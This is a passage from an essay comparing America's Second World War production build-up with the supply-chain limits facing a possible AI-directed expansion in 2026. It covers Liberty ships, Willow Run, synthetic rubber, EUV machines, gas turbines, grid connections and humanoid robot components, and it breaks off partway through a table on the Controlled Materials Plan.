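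The ship that could be built this quickly was itself slow, making about 11 knots. In July 1941 a newspaper article called the fleet an ideal target for dive-bombers and submarines. It reported that senior officials agreed 16 knots would be better. The Commission kept the design but did not freeze every detail. Bourneuf notes that finished ships had some of the equipment the first plans had left out, including radio direction finders.

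### Willow Run

Ford also started with an existing product, the B-24 bomber, but it had not been designed for mass production. Ford wanted parts that fitted together without the hand adjustment that aircraft mechanics were used to. Its engineers divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and then 69 smaller ones, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The Ann Arbor District Library reports that the aircraft's 1,225,000 parts required more than 30,000 stamping dies, the shaped blocks used to press sheet metal. Ford would have needed that many for eight or nine changes of car model.

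Ford broke ground on the plant on 18 April 1941. Three years later, in April 1944, the plant reached its full rate, the promised bomber an hour, finishing 453 aircraft in 468 working hours.

The Henry Ford puts much of the blame on the government's repeated design changes, which required slow and expensive alterations to the assembly line. *The Production Record* adds that Ford had trouble adapting car-making methods to airframes and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. Most other airframe makers got into production sooner. Ford's choice of tooling therefore probably explains part of the delay, because steel dies are a bad investment for parts that are about to change.

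The tooling eventually proved useful, but not for long. In September 1944 Ford was planning to raise output to 650 bombers a month when the government cut its order sharply. The war was shifting towards Japan, and the Army wanted the newer B-29.

### What a design freeze costs

Changing a design interrupts production, while freezing it means making a worse product for longer. Suppose a redesign stops a robot factory for three months and makes every later robot 50 per cent more useful (the numbers are invented). The factory loses three months of output and then gains the equivalent of half a month's output every month, so it catches up six months after restarting. In general,

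months to catch up = months of lost output ÷ gain in usefulness.

If the gain were only 10 per cent, catching up would take 30 months, and the company would do better to save the change for a later redesign. Faster design work by AI would bring good ideas sooner, but companies would also be tempted to change a product before they had made up the output lost to the last change. For robots that build robots, the loss is larger than the formula indicates, because lower output also delays the next round of growth.

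In 1940, aircraft manufacturers asked the government to freeze designs. *The Production Record* reports that the Air Corps hoped to build its programme around a few proven models, but combat kept revealing the need for more armour, fuel or guns, and the needs differed between the desert and the Arctic. The Army let factories keep making a standard model and had the finished aircraft altered elsewhere. The first modification centre opened in January 1942, and at their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people, equal to about 2 per cent of the 2.1 million working in the aircraft industry and its suppliers at the end of 1943. Military depots also did much of the modification work, so the full effort was larger, but it still looks modest compared with repeatedly stopping the assembly lines.

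A robot maker could do this more easily. It could freeze the body's design, keep production going and send better software to robots customers already own. It could also replace a hand without replacing the robot. But software can't repair a worn joint, so this works only if the body's design is good enough to freeze.

### Synthetic rubber

Synthetic rubber is the best counterexample to the claim that wartime factories made mature products. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off 97 per cent of America's natural rubber supply, and the United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry to replace it.

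Other countries were making synthetic rubber on a large scale before the war, so American chemists did not have to invent it. The Soviet Union opened the world's first large synthetic rubber plant in 1932, according to *Innovation in the USSR*. By 1935, German factories were making large quantities of Buna-S, the type the United States chose, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). Buna-S combines about three parts butadiene, a gas, with one part styrene. American companies already sold styrene but had little experience making butadiene, which had no other commercial use. The oil industry's preferred process for making butadiene was untested, according to *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025).

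A committee appointed by Roosevelt found in September 1942 that nobody had yet made butadiene, made styrene or combined the two into synthetic rubber on anything like the planned scale (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942, *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*). The standard plant for combining them was a compromise between four companies' designs, and nobody had ever operated one. Tyre makers needed about a third more time to work with synthetic rubber, and heavy-duty tyres still needed a good deal of natural rubber. Tests of rubber quality were also unsettled, and the government laboratory now called NIST helped to standardize them from 1943.

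The committee nevertheless advised a freeze. It thought better processes would probably be proven before the planned plants had produced much rubber, but told the government to "bull the present program through" and to treat any new process as an addition. The programme already included several ways of making butadiene, which reduced the risk. Field gives the capacity and output of the plants that had opened by June 1944, which is enough to work out how well each performed.

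| Source of butadiene | Opened | Capacity (long tons a year) | Output to June 1944, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | February 1943 | 80,000 | 133% |
| Petroleum | April 1943 | 30,000 | 59% |
| Petroleum | May 1943 | 15,000 | 118% |
| Alcohol | July 1943 | 80,000 | 119% |
| Alcohol | August 1943 | 60,000 | 136% |
| Petroleum | February 1944 | 100,000 | 44% |
| Petroleum | April 1944 | 50,000 | 29% |

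(The shares count each plant's opening month as a full month.)

The two newest petroleum plants had been running for five months at most, so their low figures may reflect the start-up period. The plant that opened in April 1943 is better evidence of trouble with the process, although another petroleum plant opened a month later and beat its rated capacity. By June 1944 the alcohol plants had made about three-quarters of all the butadiene. The government was lucky to have a second process that worked, because it had planned to get nearly all its butadiene from petroleum and added most of the alcohol capacity only in May 1942, under pressure from farm states.

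The committee hoped for 400,000 tons of Buna-S in 1943 and warned that a four-month delay in construction would cut this to less than 200,000. According to the Polymer Science Learning Center, factories made about 3,700 tons in 1942, 182,000 in 1943 and 670,000 in 1944. Output in 1943 was therefore in line with the pessimistic forecast, but it more than tripled the next year.

Denain and Rivière say that the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build, but indecision took up much of that time. A plan existed by November 1940. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, cancelled it in February 1941 because he did not want to waste money on expensive plants. At the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor, construction had not begun on any butadiene plant. In January 1942 the government set a target of 400,000 tons a year, and within about two years the industry was exceeding that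 rate. Construction could be very quick once it started. At Institute, West Virginia, up to 7,000 men worked around the clock, and the units that combined butadiene with styrene were running seven months after construction began, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

Measured from the decision to build on a large scale, the new synthetic rubber industry took less time than Willow Run, which made an existing bomber. A settled design is evidently not essential for speed. A country in a hurry can build plants for several unproven processes at once and accept that some will disappoint. But the United States knew that synthetic rubber was possible and roughly how to make it, because other countries had been making it for years. The maker of a general-purpose robot has no such example to follow.

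### Buildings, solar panels and turbines

Much of an AI-directed expansion would use products whose designs are at least as settled as the Liberty ship's. Solar panels are the simplest example, because factories already make enormous numbers of nearly identical ones. A data-centre building is mostly a large shed with heavy-duty power and cooling. Its shell can stay the same for years, but each new generation of chips may need different cooling and wiring, so a builder who freezes the whole design too early may have to replace some of those systems.

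Gas turbines are also an established product, but they are difficult to make, and buyers face long waits. The Maritime Commission had a similar problem in 1941. Turbines were the better ship engine and engineers understood them well, but the shipyards could not get enough gears. The Commission got its ships quickly by choosing an engine that suppliers could deliver. A power company in a hurry could do the same by buying less efficient generators, or solar panels with batteries.

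### New chips and new reactors

A chip maker that wants more of its current chips can copy a factory that already works. A new generation of chips is more like rubber, because the manufacturer has to run trial batches through hundreds of steps, find out why some of the chips fail, and adjust the process until enough of them work. A batch can take months to pass through the factory, which limits how quickly even an excellent engineer can learn from it. Freezing the design would avoid this, but chips improve so fast that a freeze would soon become expensive. Manufacturers will probably compromise by building copies of today's factories while using a few others to develop the next process.

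Nuclear power also has settled and unsettled designs. A company can order another water-cooled reactor of a type that already runs, though building it may still take many years. Most newer types, such as those cooled by molten salt, have little or no commercial operating record. Their developers need a licence and then a first unit that works. A government could shorten the licensing, but testing how fuel and metal age under radiation would still take time. Ordering fifty copies before the first has run would repeat the gamble of 1942 with a product much harder to repair. New reactor types are therefore unlikely to contribute much in the first few years of an expansion.

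### Humanoid robots in 2026

According to Denain and Rivière, most humanoid robots could not do much useful work in April 2026. Cotra thinks software is the main problem, while Lee thinks it is the robots' bodies. If Cotra is right, manufacturers may already have a body design that is nearly good enough to freeze. If Lee is right, they would be tooling up for a product that still needs major changes, as Ford did.

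Hands are the least settled part of robot design. Lee pointed out that a human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it. His interviewer, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers do not yet have sensors that can record what a hand feels, so AI systems lack suitable data to learn from. Others reply that robots could combine different kinds of sensors, as driverless cars supplement cameras with radar and lidar. Cotra accepted that poor hands might be a real limit and wanted to know more about the causes.

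Manufacturers have not agreed on how complicated a robot's hand should be. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints. Denain and Rivière note that the AI company Physical Intelligence has done very precise work with simple grippers. Grippers would be the equivalent of the Liberty ship's piston engine, an inferior part that factories could make in large numbers right away. A robot with grippers would not do every human job, but an expansion would not need it to.

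Reliability and service life are harder problems. Lee contrasted a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. He offered this as an illustration and not as a measurement of any particular robot. It matters because the number of robots at work depends on how long they last:

working robots = robots made per year × service life in years.

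A forecast of annual robot output is a poor guide to how much work the robots could do, because it leaves out how long they last. A steady output of ten million a year would keep 50 million at work if each lasted five years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasted a week. Repairs would raise the second figure, but they would use parts and labour.

Testing for durability also takes time. Running a robot joint for 20,000 hours, about ten years of ordinary shifts, takes two years and three months even without a break. Engineers can shorten the test with heavier loads, and running a thousand robots at once will expose early faults quickly, but neither method fully shows how a robot ages in ordinary use. A company with eager customers would probably start selling before the tests finished and replace the parts that failed, as the Army did with the B-29, doing much of its testing in combat.

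Robotic arms, unlike humanoids, are a mature product, and Lee observes that for most tasks a simpler machine can do 90 per cent of the work while a person does the rest. An expansion could therefore start with arms, wheeled robots and AI-directed human labour before humanoids are ready. Machinery, metals and electricity, the goods that Binder's planner expands first, are also produced mostly with established designs. The unsettled design of humanoids is a stronger reason to doubt that the need for human labour will end early than to doubt that construction can start quickly.

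## Supply chains for chips, power plants and robots

A company that starts building quickly can still wait years for parts. Sceptics expect such delays to slow an AI-directed expansion, because a chip plant now depends on thousands of suppliers in many countries, while a tank factory in 1942 got most of its supplies from within the United States. But a longer supply chain need not take longer to expand if all the suppliers can expand at the same time.

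### Expanding together or in turn

A robot maker buys gears from one tier of suppliers, the gear makers buy grinding machines from a second, and the builders of those machines buy castings from a third. Suppose, for illustration, that the three tiers need 12, 18 and 24 months to double their output. If all three start at once, and each can expand with what its own suppliers already make, the robot maker waits 24 months for all three to double. If each tier can start only after the one below it delivers its new output, the wait is 54 months.

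together: longest of (12, 18, 24) = 24 months

in turn: 12 + 18 + 24 = 54 months

Adding a fourth tier that needed 20 months would leave the total at 24 months if all the tiers expanded at once, but raise it to 74 months if they expanded one after another. The number of tiers therefore matters only to the extent that they have to expand in sequence.

Most real chains fall between the two. Grinding-machine builders already sell machines every month, so a gear maker can usually get a few by outbidding another customer. That works while the expansion is small compared with the grinding-machine industry. If gear makers want more machines in a year than the whole industry produces, they have to wait for the industry to grow.

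Tiers can also expand one after another for organizational rather than physical reasons. Suppose each tier waits six months to see whether its customers are expanding before it commits any money. The gear makers start at once, the machine builders in month 6 and the foundries in month 12, so the foundries finish in month 36. They could finish 12 months sooner if someone convinced them on the first day that the orders were coming.

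### Machine tools and aluminium in the war

Wartime supply chains had bottlenecks too. The first serious one was machine tools (the lathes, mills and grinders that cut metal to shape). According to Gordon and Krenn, toolmakers were already working at full capacity in January 1941. Toolmakers also needed machine tools to expand, so each one they kept left one fewer for aircraft factories.

American toolmakers raised their shipments from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942, growth of roughly 1.9x a year. They ran longer shifts and subcontracted work to other firms, including makers of printing and textile machinery. Toolmakers had been reluctant to build new factories because surplus government tools had ruined their market after the First World War. To overcome this reluctance, the government ordered standard tools before any arms maker had asked for them and accepted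 the risk that none would. Shipments peaked at the end of 1942, more than a year before aircraft deliveries did.

Aluminium was an even narrower choke point, because one company, Alcoa, made all of America's new aluminium in 1940. Aircraft makers were running short by early 1941. Reynolds Metals, a former Alcoa customer, began smelting in May 1941, within a year of getting a government loan. The government also paid for new smelters, most of which Alcoa ran. Federal dams in the Northwest supplied much of the electricity, and Canada sold the United States large amounts of aluminium. American output rose more than fivefold between 1939 and 1943, and by 1944 the government was closing smelters it no longer needed.

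Each wartime shortage lasted two to three years, so the war is poor evidence that a supply chain with a choke point, or even a single supplier, cannot expand quickly. But Reynolds could enter the aluminum business within a year because the smelting process was more than fifty years old and the patents had expired. Some of today's choke points are in industries that are much harder for a newcomer to enter.

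### From permit to finished chips

A chip plant, or fab, is a good test of how much a modern supply chain can be sped up, because AI companies want more chips than the industry can make. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* lists, by region, the typical times for getting a fab built, as published by Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on almost 300 fabs.

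| Stage | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design before construction starts | 6 months | 14 months |
| Construction | 13 months | 24 months |
| Total | 19 months | 38 months |

(Design work continues for several months after construction starts.)

Sources differ on what the builders have finished by the end of this period. Semiconductor Digest, reporting a talk by Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz, counts the American total up to when the plant can start making wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. But Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* ends the 19 months in Taiwan at "handover", when the builders pass the plant to its owner. Older data fit Exyte's version better. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, found that plants in Taiwan took an average of 642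 days, or 21 months, from the start of construction to the start of production between 2010 and 2020. That is eight months longer than Exyte's construction time.

American fabs took an average of 918 days to build over the same decade, up from 665 in the 1990s, which was only slightly longer than Taiwan's recent average. Fabs became far more complicated in the meantime, but Taiwanese builders took little longer than before, so the added complexity cannot explain most of the American slowdown. Tom's Hardware attributes the gap to slow American permitting and to Taiwanese crews working around the clock. Blaschitz attributes much of it to experience, and says that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing includes because the builders do this work every day.

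That supports a suspicion Lee raised in the debate with Cotra. Lee doubted that routine labour was holding back chip production, since fabs have already automated most of it, and wondered whether the real obstacle in America was expertise that is hard to write down. An AI system that had watched Taiwanese crews at work might supply some of that expertise. It would be most useful before handover, where the United States could save 19 months.

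After handover, the owner has to fill the plant with machines. A typical large fab holds about 2,000, each with around 50 connections to power, gases, water and drains, or about 100,000 connections in all. Engineers then have to qualify every machine, which means proving that it performs as it should. SupplyICs' *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis* allows 12 to 15 months for installing and qualifying the machines and 6 to 12 more for raising output and the share of chips that work. SupplyICs is not a strong source, but its figures are close to TSMC's. C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, told investors in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output (TSMC, 2026).

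Adding these stages to Exyte's totals gives 37 to 46 months in Taiwan and 56 to 65 in the United States. If AI direction brought American builders up to Taiwanese speed, an American fab would reach full output about 1.5 times as fast. To go faster still, AI would have to shorten work that takes even Taiwan's builders, the most practised in the world, about three years.

TSMC's plants in Arizona show both kinds of delay. The company announced the first in 2020 and started commercial production there in the last quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. It had finished constructing the second by April 2026. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, machines were due to start moving in during the fourth quarter of that year, and TSMC is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2027. Even if production starts in July 2027, that will be more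 than fourteen months after the company declared construction complete. TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona plant on 4 December 2026 and has given no production date for it, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

To get some extra chips more quickly, TSMC is converting machines in Taiwan from an older process to the newer one that AI companies want, much as carmakers reused their machine tools in 1942. This reduces its production of older chips.

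### The only maker of the most advanced machines

The most important machines in a leading-edge fab use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them (Ehsan, 2026, *ASML Says Its Customers Want More Machines Than It Can Build*). In July 2026, ASML said it could make about 65 of its standard EUV machines that year (ASML, 2026). It planned to add 30 per cent for 2027 and was looking into adding another 30 per cent for 2028.

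By October ASML expected even this to fall short of demand and was considering a further expansion (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). *Neue Bestellungen erst ab 2029* (Niederste-Berg) reports that ASML's EUV capacity is sold out until 2028 and that new orders are possible only from 2029. ASML is growing 1.3x a year, compared with 1.9x for American toolmakers between 1939 and 1942.

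The effect of this queue depends on where the buyer builds. Suppose a newcomer decides in December 2026 to build a fab and gets its first EUV machines 25 months later, in January 2029. In Taiwan, the building would take 19 months and be ready six months before the machines arrived. In the United States, it would take 38 months, so the wait for the machines would not delay the project. If AI then cut the American building time by 19 months, to 19, the project would finish only 13 months sooner, because the newcomer would still have to wait 25 months for ASML's machines.

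Part of the wait for EUV machines is physical. Each machine is so large that ASML ships it in 40 freight containers, and its mirrors, made by the German company Zeiss, are among the most precise objects anybody makes. But Zeiss and ASML can expand at the same time, and this year's capacity of 65 machines reflects a choice ASML made some years ago, when it expected less demand, rather than a physical limit.

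A second supplier of EUV machines would probably take much longer to emerge than a second supplier of aluminium did. ASML took about two decades to turn EUV from a research project into a machine that chipmakers could use in mass production. Very capable AI might shorten that a great deal, but a rival would still have to build and test several generations of prototypes. For the first few years of an expansion, the supply of EUV machines will be limited to what ASML and its suppliers can make.

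TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, because it plans capacity with toolmakers well in advance. ASML's queue may therefore mainly delay companies that decide late to expand, including any that an AI-directed expansion would bring into chipmaking.

### Why chipmakers don't build more

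TSMC could presumably order even more machines if it can get them and its customers want more chips than it can make. On the same call, an analyst asked Wei how the company decides how much to build. Wei replied that every customer was telling the truth about its needs, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Each chief executive is planning for an aggressive share of the market, and they cannot all get it. TSMC therefore discounts the total and checks how far its customers' data centres have progressed, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

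Despite Wei's caution, TSMC is spending much more on new capacity than in recent years. In July it raised its planned spending for 2026 from between $52 billion and $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion, compared with $101 billion over the previous three years combined. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but cannot rule out a dip before then. A fab that TSMC starts today will reach full output at about that time, so a dip could leave the company with expensive machines and too few orders.

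So the present chip shortage is partly a queue caused by suppliers' reluctance to expand, as in 1940, when toolmakers held back because they remembered the 1920s. Customers could shorten the queue by paying in advance, and a government could shorten it by financing new capacity. Better forecasts would help less, because demand for AI chips in 2030 depends on decisions that many companies haven't yet made. Even if TSMC became certain of future demand tomorrow, its first additional fab would still need about two years of process time after handover to get its machines working and reach full output. Developing a new generation of chips as well brings the total to five to seven years, by Wei's estimate.

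Cotra argued in the *Asterisk* debate that TSMC was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected within a year or two. On these figures, she was right about the shortage, and deciding to expand only once it appears would not relieve it for several years.

### Gas turbines and transformers

Many American developers want to power AI chips by burning gas, but makers of heavy gas turbines have sold their output years ahead. Javier Cavada, Mitsubishi Power's head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, put the industry's delivery times at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). The trade website Clean Power Press gives a similar range, along with the wait before the boom and the current wait for the large transformers that raise a power station's voltage for long-distance transmission. At the start of the decade,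 buyers typically waited about a year for these transformers.

| Equipment | Wait before the boom | Wait in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy gas turbine | 18–24 months | 48–60 months |
| Large transformer | about 12 months | 24–36 months |

The older waits are a useful guide to how long manufacturing takes, though they probably included some queueing. A turbine takes no longer to make than it did in 2021, so manufacturers presumably still need at most 18 to 24 months to cast, machine, assemble and test one. The rest of the current wait is time in the queue, two to three and a half years for a turbine and one to two years for a transformer.

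Orders at the American manufacturer GE Vernova show how the queue got so long. By July 2026 it had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts of turbines, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). The company makes about 20 gigawatts a year and aims for 24 in 2028 and around 30 in 2030, according to the website AlgeriaTech. If output rises steadily between those targets, GE Vernova will clear its present backlog early in 2031, the delivery date Jaffe (2026) gives.

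Siemens Energy, a German rival, seems to be in a slightly better position, though its executives have given different dates. In April an American sales executive said the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). In June another executive told S&P Global that it was fully booked until its 2028 financial year and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were going very quickly.

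A rise from 20 to 30 gigawatts in four years is growth of about 1.1x a year, which is very slow by wartime standards. It is also small compared with the rise in turbine prices, which the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects to be almost three times as high in 2027 as in 2019, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. Wood Mackenzie puts worldwide orders at 110 gigawatts in late 2025 and manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts a year.

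Past losses probably explain much of this restraint. According to the investor abhayterminal in *gas turbines the unsung kingmakers*, GE wrote off $23 billion in 2018, mostly from buying the power business of the French company Alstom, and cut 12,000 jobs. Siemens Energy's American executive said that the company had received more orders in the past eighteen months than in the previous two decades. A manufacturer with that history has good reason to wonder whether orders will stay this high.

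Wood Mackenzie also blames shortages of skilled workers and components, so fear of overbuilding is only part of the explanation. The blades in the hottest part of a turbine are difficult castings that only a few foundries can make, and AlgeriaTech notes that new casting and forging lines take years to set up. If turbine makers and foundries expanded at the same time, the wait would be as long as the slower expansion took, perhaps two or three years. If the foundries waited to see the turbine makers' new factories before expanding, it could be twice as long. A buyer who guaranteed orders to both in 2026 could therefore probably have many more turbines by 2029 or 2030, but hardly any more by 2027.

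The same goes for transformers, though the delay is shorter. Workers wind the coils, dry the insulation and test each large unit separately, which takes months, but the factories are simpler than turbine factories. Most of the present wait comes from the backlog of orders rather than the time physically needed to build a transformer.

### Connecting to the grid

New power stations also have to connect to the grid, as do data centres that buy power from it. The grid operator studies whether its lines can carry the extra power, and any new lines and substations needed then have to be built. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 had typically applied to connect about five years earlier, compared with under two years for those completed in 2008. Large users of power can wait even longer. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the world's biggest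 cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned developers of very large data centres that they might wait up to seven years.

Some of this is process time, since a new substation needs large transformers and a crew can easily spend a year or more on a high-voltage line. But much of it comes from applications for projects that will never be built. Developers apply in several places at once and build in whichever offers them power first, and most of the power projects that apply to connect are never finished. A grid operator therefore has the same problem as Wei. If it builds for every applicant, ordinary customers may pay for lines that nobody uses, but if it studies every application carefully, serious developers have to wait behind the others.

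The queue for grid connections is mainly an organizational problem, more so than the queue for turbines. The grid operator could charge a large deposit, drop the applicants who won't pay it and start building for the rest. Getting permission for a power line's route is harder to speed up, because landowners and local governments can object for years, and neither better engineering nor more orders would stop them.

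### What a large data centre waits for

Constructing the data centre is the quick part. A large one usually takes one to two years and can take much less. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and said the work took 122 days. The grid could not supply enough power in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

The 122 days are a fair example of how fast an urgent project can move today, but they understate the full build time. They leave out the time other companies took to make the chips, and the factory was already standing. Trailer-mounted turbines burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a large power station, and there are not enough of them for every developer to use.

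A large AI data centre planned at the end of 2026 would probably wait longest for electricity. Its own heavy turbine would take four to five years to arrive, and a grid connection in a crowded area could take longer. Transformers take two to three years and the building one to two. These waits can run at the same time, so a developer who ordered everything on the first day could expect to open in about five years. Faster construction of the building would not bring that date forward.

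For the industry as a whole, chips may be the tighter limit. An analyst told Wei in April that all of TSMC's customers seemed to regard wafers as their biggest constraint. In July Wei said that a shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins several chips into one unit, was limiting customers' growth. Chips can be the tighter limit for the industry even if power takes longer to obtain. One developer can get chips ahead of another by paying more or ordering earlier, and can find a site with available power, but all the developers together can't get more chips than TSMC and its few rivals make. A forecaster should therefore look at power supply to estimate when a particular data centre will open, but start with the fabs already under construction to estimate how much computing the world will add by 2029.

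A source of power is also easier to replace than a leading-edge chip, because the factories that make smaller engines, solar panels and batteries have much more room to grow. The only substitute for a leading-edge chip is a larger number of older chips, which use more electricity for the same work.

### Robots and the shortage after the first

Robots have a broader supply chain than chips, with no single company in ASML's position. Precision reducers are the tightest limit on humanoid production, but if their supply grew, other components would become the limit. Denain and Rivière also estimated how many humanoids the world's current output of other components could support if all of it went into humanoids.

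| Component | Humanoids a year | Increase needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8x |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8x |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 6.7x |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 4x |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7x |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2x |

(An encoder measures the exact position of a joint. Roller and ball screws turn a motor's rotation into a push or a pull.)

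Denain and Rivière think the true numbers are probably higher, because manufacturers publish little about their output. But a robot industry that fixed its shortage of reducers would soon run short of sensors and encoders, and then of screws. If companies noticed each shortage only when it stopped production, and each took a year to fix, the six rows and the reducers could take six years, since sensors and encoders would run short together. If they ordered everything at the start, it would take one year. A wartime planning board would have struggled to list everything needed for thousands of products, but an ordinary engineering firm can now do so for a robot with a known design.

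Reducers and screws both need very accurate grinding, so if their makers expanded suddenly, they would compete for machines from the same builders, as aircraft and tank factories competed for machine tools in 1940. This is where one stage of the robot supply chain is most likely to have to wait for another to expand first. The builders of grinding machines also sell to the car and aircraft industries, which are far larger than the robot industry. If those customers agreed or were forced to wait, the builders' existing output would probably be enough to equip production of the first few million robots a year.

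## State priority and central allocation, then and now

To get grinding machines sooner, a robot maker today would have to persuade larger customers to give up their places in the queue. In 1942 the American government could order companies to give up their places, and could stop them from making their usual products altogether. Officials went through two years of failed schemes before they settled on a way to use that power, and historians disagree about how much it added to output.

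### Contracts, plants and stop orders

The first measures, in 1940, dealt with companies that were reluctant to take war work. A letter contract let a company start hiring, buying tools and ordering materials before it had agreed on a price with the government. If they never agreed, the government covered what the company had spent. Congress also let the Army and Navy choose contractors without competitive bidding and pay part of the price in advance. Many final contracts paid the company's costs plus a fee, so it had little reason to delay work or keep costs down.

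Negotiation therefore no longer delayed a project whose site and design were ready. Other preparations still could, as they did at the Army's Iowa shell plant in 2025.

Companies also feared being left with an arms factory when the orders stopped. Gropman describes two remedies from the summer of 1940. A law of 25 June allowed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, to finance war plants. A second measure, which passed the Senate Finance Committee by 11 votes to 10, let companies deduct the cost of a war plant from their taxable profits over five years. For example, a company that would otherwise have written off a $10 million factory over 20 years could deduct $2 million a year instead of $500,000, while war orders were still coming in.

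Stopping civilian production was politically harder, and the government's power to do so was of limited use until companies and voters would tolerate it. In March 1941 the Office of Production Management told aluminium producers to fill defence orders first, and soon put copper, steel, nickel and rubber under similar controls. That July Leon Henderson, who ran a separate agency for prices and civilian supply, ordered cuts in car production. The industrialists at the Office of Production Management insisted the decision was theirs, and in August Roosevelt took civilian supply away from Henderson. Roosevelt had declared an unlimited national emergency in May, but the government did not end car production until two months after Pearl Harbor.

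### Why priority ratings failed

Officials also graded war contracts by urgency, and a manufacturer had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains how the A-1 rating stopped distinguishing the most urgent orders. An official who rated every contract A-1 avoided the blame if one came in late. Contractors could pass ratings on to their own suppliers, and they preferred A-1 too. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, and later added higher ones.

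Adding grades could not solve the problem, because a rating ranks orders but does not limit how much people can order. If a mill can roll 100 tons of steel plate and has top-rated orders for 150, its managers still have to choose which third to leave unfilled.

The War Production Board, which took over in January 1942, tried to set the quantity of materials each manufacturer could buy through its Production Requirements Plan. Manufacturers reported their contracts and stocks, and the Board decided how much of each material they could have. It had too few staff to do this for so many firms, and Time wrote that the plan had been strangled in its own red tape. The Board's head, Donald Nelson, had also let the Army and Navy place orders without its approval, so the Board did not control demand for the materials it was dividing up.

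### The feasibility dispute of 1942

The Army and Navy were ordering more than the country could make. Simon Kuznets worked this out for the Board's planning committee, chaired by a fellow economist, Robert Nathan. Kuznets estimated the most the economy could produce, subtracted what civilians could not do without, and compared the remainder with the military programme. He also checked whether there would be enough metal, machine tools and workers.

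By October 1942 the planners put the 1943 programme, including work left over from 1942, at about $93 billion, but they thought the country could deliver about $75 billion.

An impossible target can reduce output. Suppose a tank needs one ton of steel for its hull and one for its engine, and the country has 160 tons. A programme for 80 tanks uses all the steel. Under a programme for 100, hull makers might get 100 tons and engine makers 60, leaving the Army with 60 tanks and 40 hulls without engines. New factories made the problem worse, because they took steel that existing ones needed.

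Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply, thought the estimates were too uncertain to justify cutting a war programme, and he opposed the economists' proposal for a new board to match strategy with production. He recommended that their reports be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". Many officers also believed that high targets encouraged manufacturers to produce more.

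The economists largely won. After heated meetings in October, the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 programme to about $80 billion, with most of the reduction falling on equipment for the Army's ground forces. The War Production Board later valued munitions, war construction and new plant in 1943 at $79.8 billion, using a slightly different definition. That suggests Kuznets was a little pessimistic but much closer to actual output than the original programme. The comparison is imperfect, because manufacturers were unlikely to exceed a target that the chiefs had already lowered.

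TSMC's chief executive faced a similar problem with his customers' combined plans in 2026. He could decline to build enough to meet all of the plans, but nobody could make the customers agree on a smaller total.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, designed a replacement for the Production Requirements Plan within six weeks of joining the Board. His replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, was announced in November 1942 and covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Almost every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so limiting them would indirectly limit demand for labour and other materials.

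1. A manufacturer listed the metal in each product, in what the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) called a bill of materials.
2. Each "claimant agency", such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, added up the needs of its programmes. There were seven agencies at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).
3. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment for the quarter.
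4. An agency that got less than it had asked for cut or postponed some of its programmes, then divided its metal among its main contractors.
5. Contractors passed numbered shares of the allotment to their suppliers along with their orders. The numbers worked like ration tickets.
6. Steel, copper and aluminium mills filled the orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the Board. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

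Companies that sold standard products to many customers applied directly to the Board.

Unlike the Production Requirements Plan, this system left most detailed decisions to people who knew the programmes, so the Board did not have to decide whether a particular factory should get copper. The figures for the last quarter of 1943 show how much of each metal the agencies asked for, received and used.

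| Share of expected supply | Agencies asked for | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 127% | 109% | 103% |
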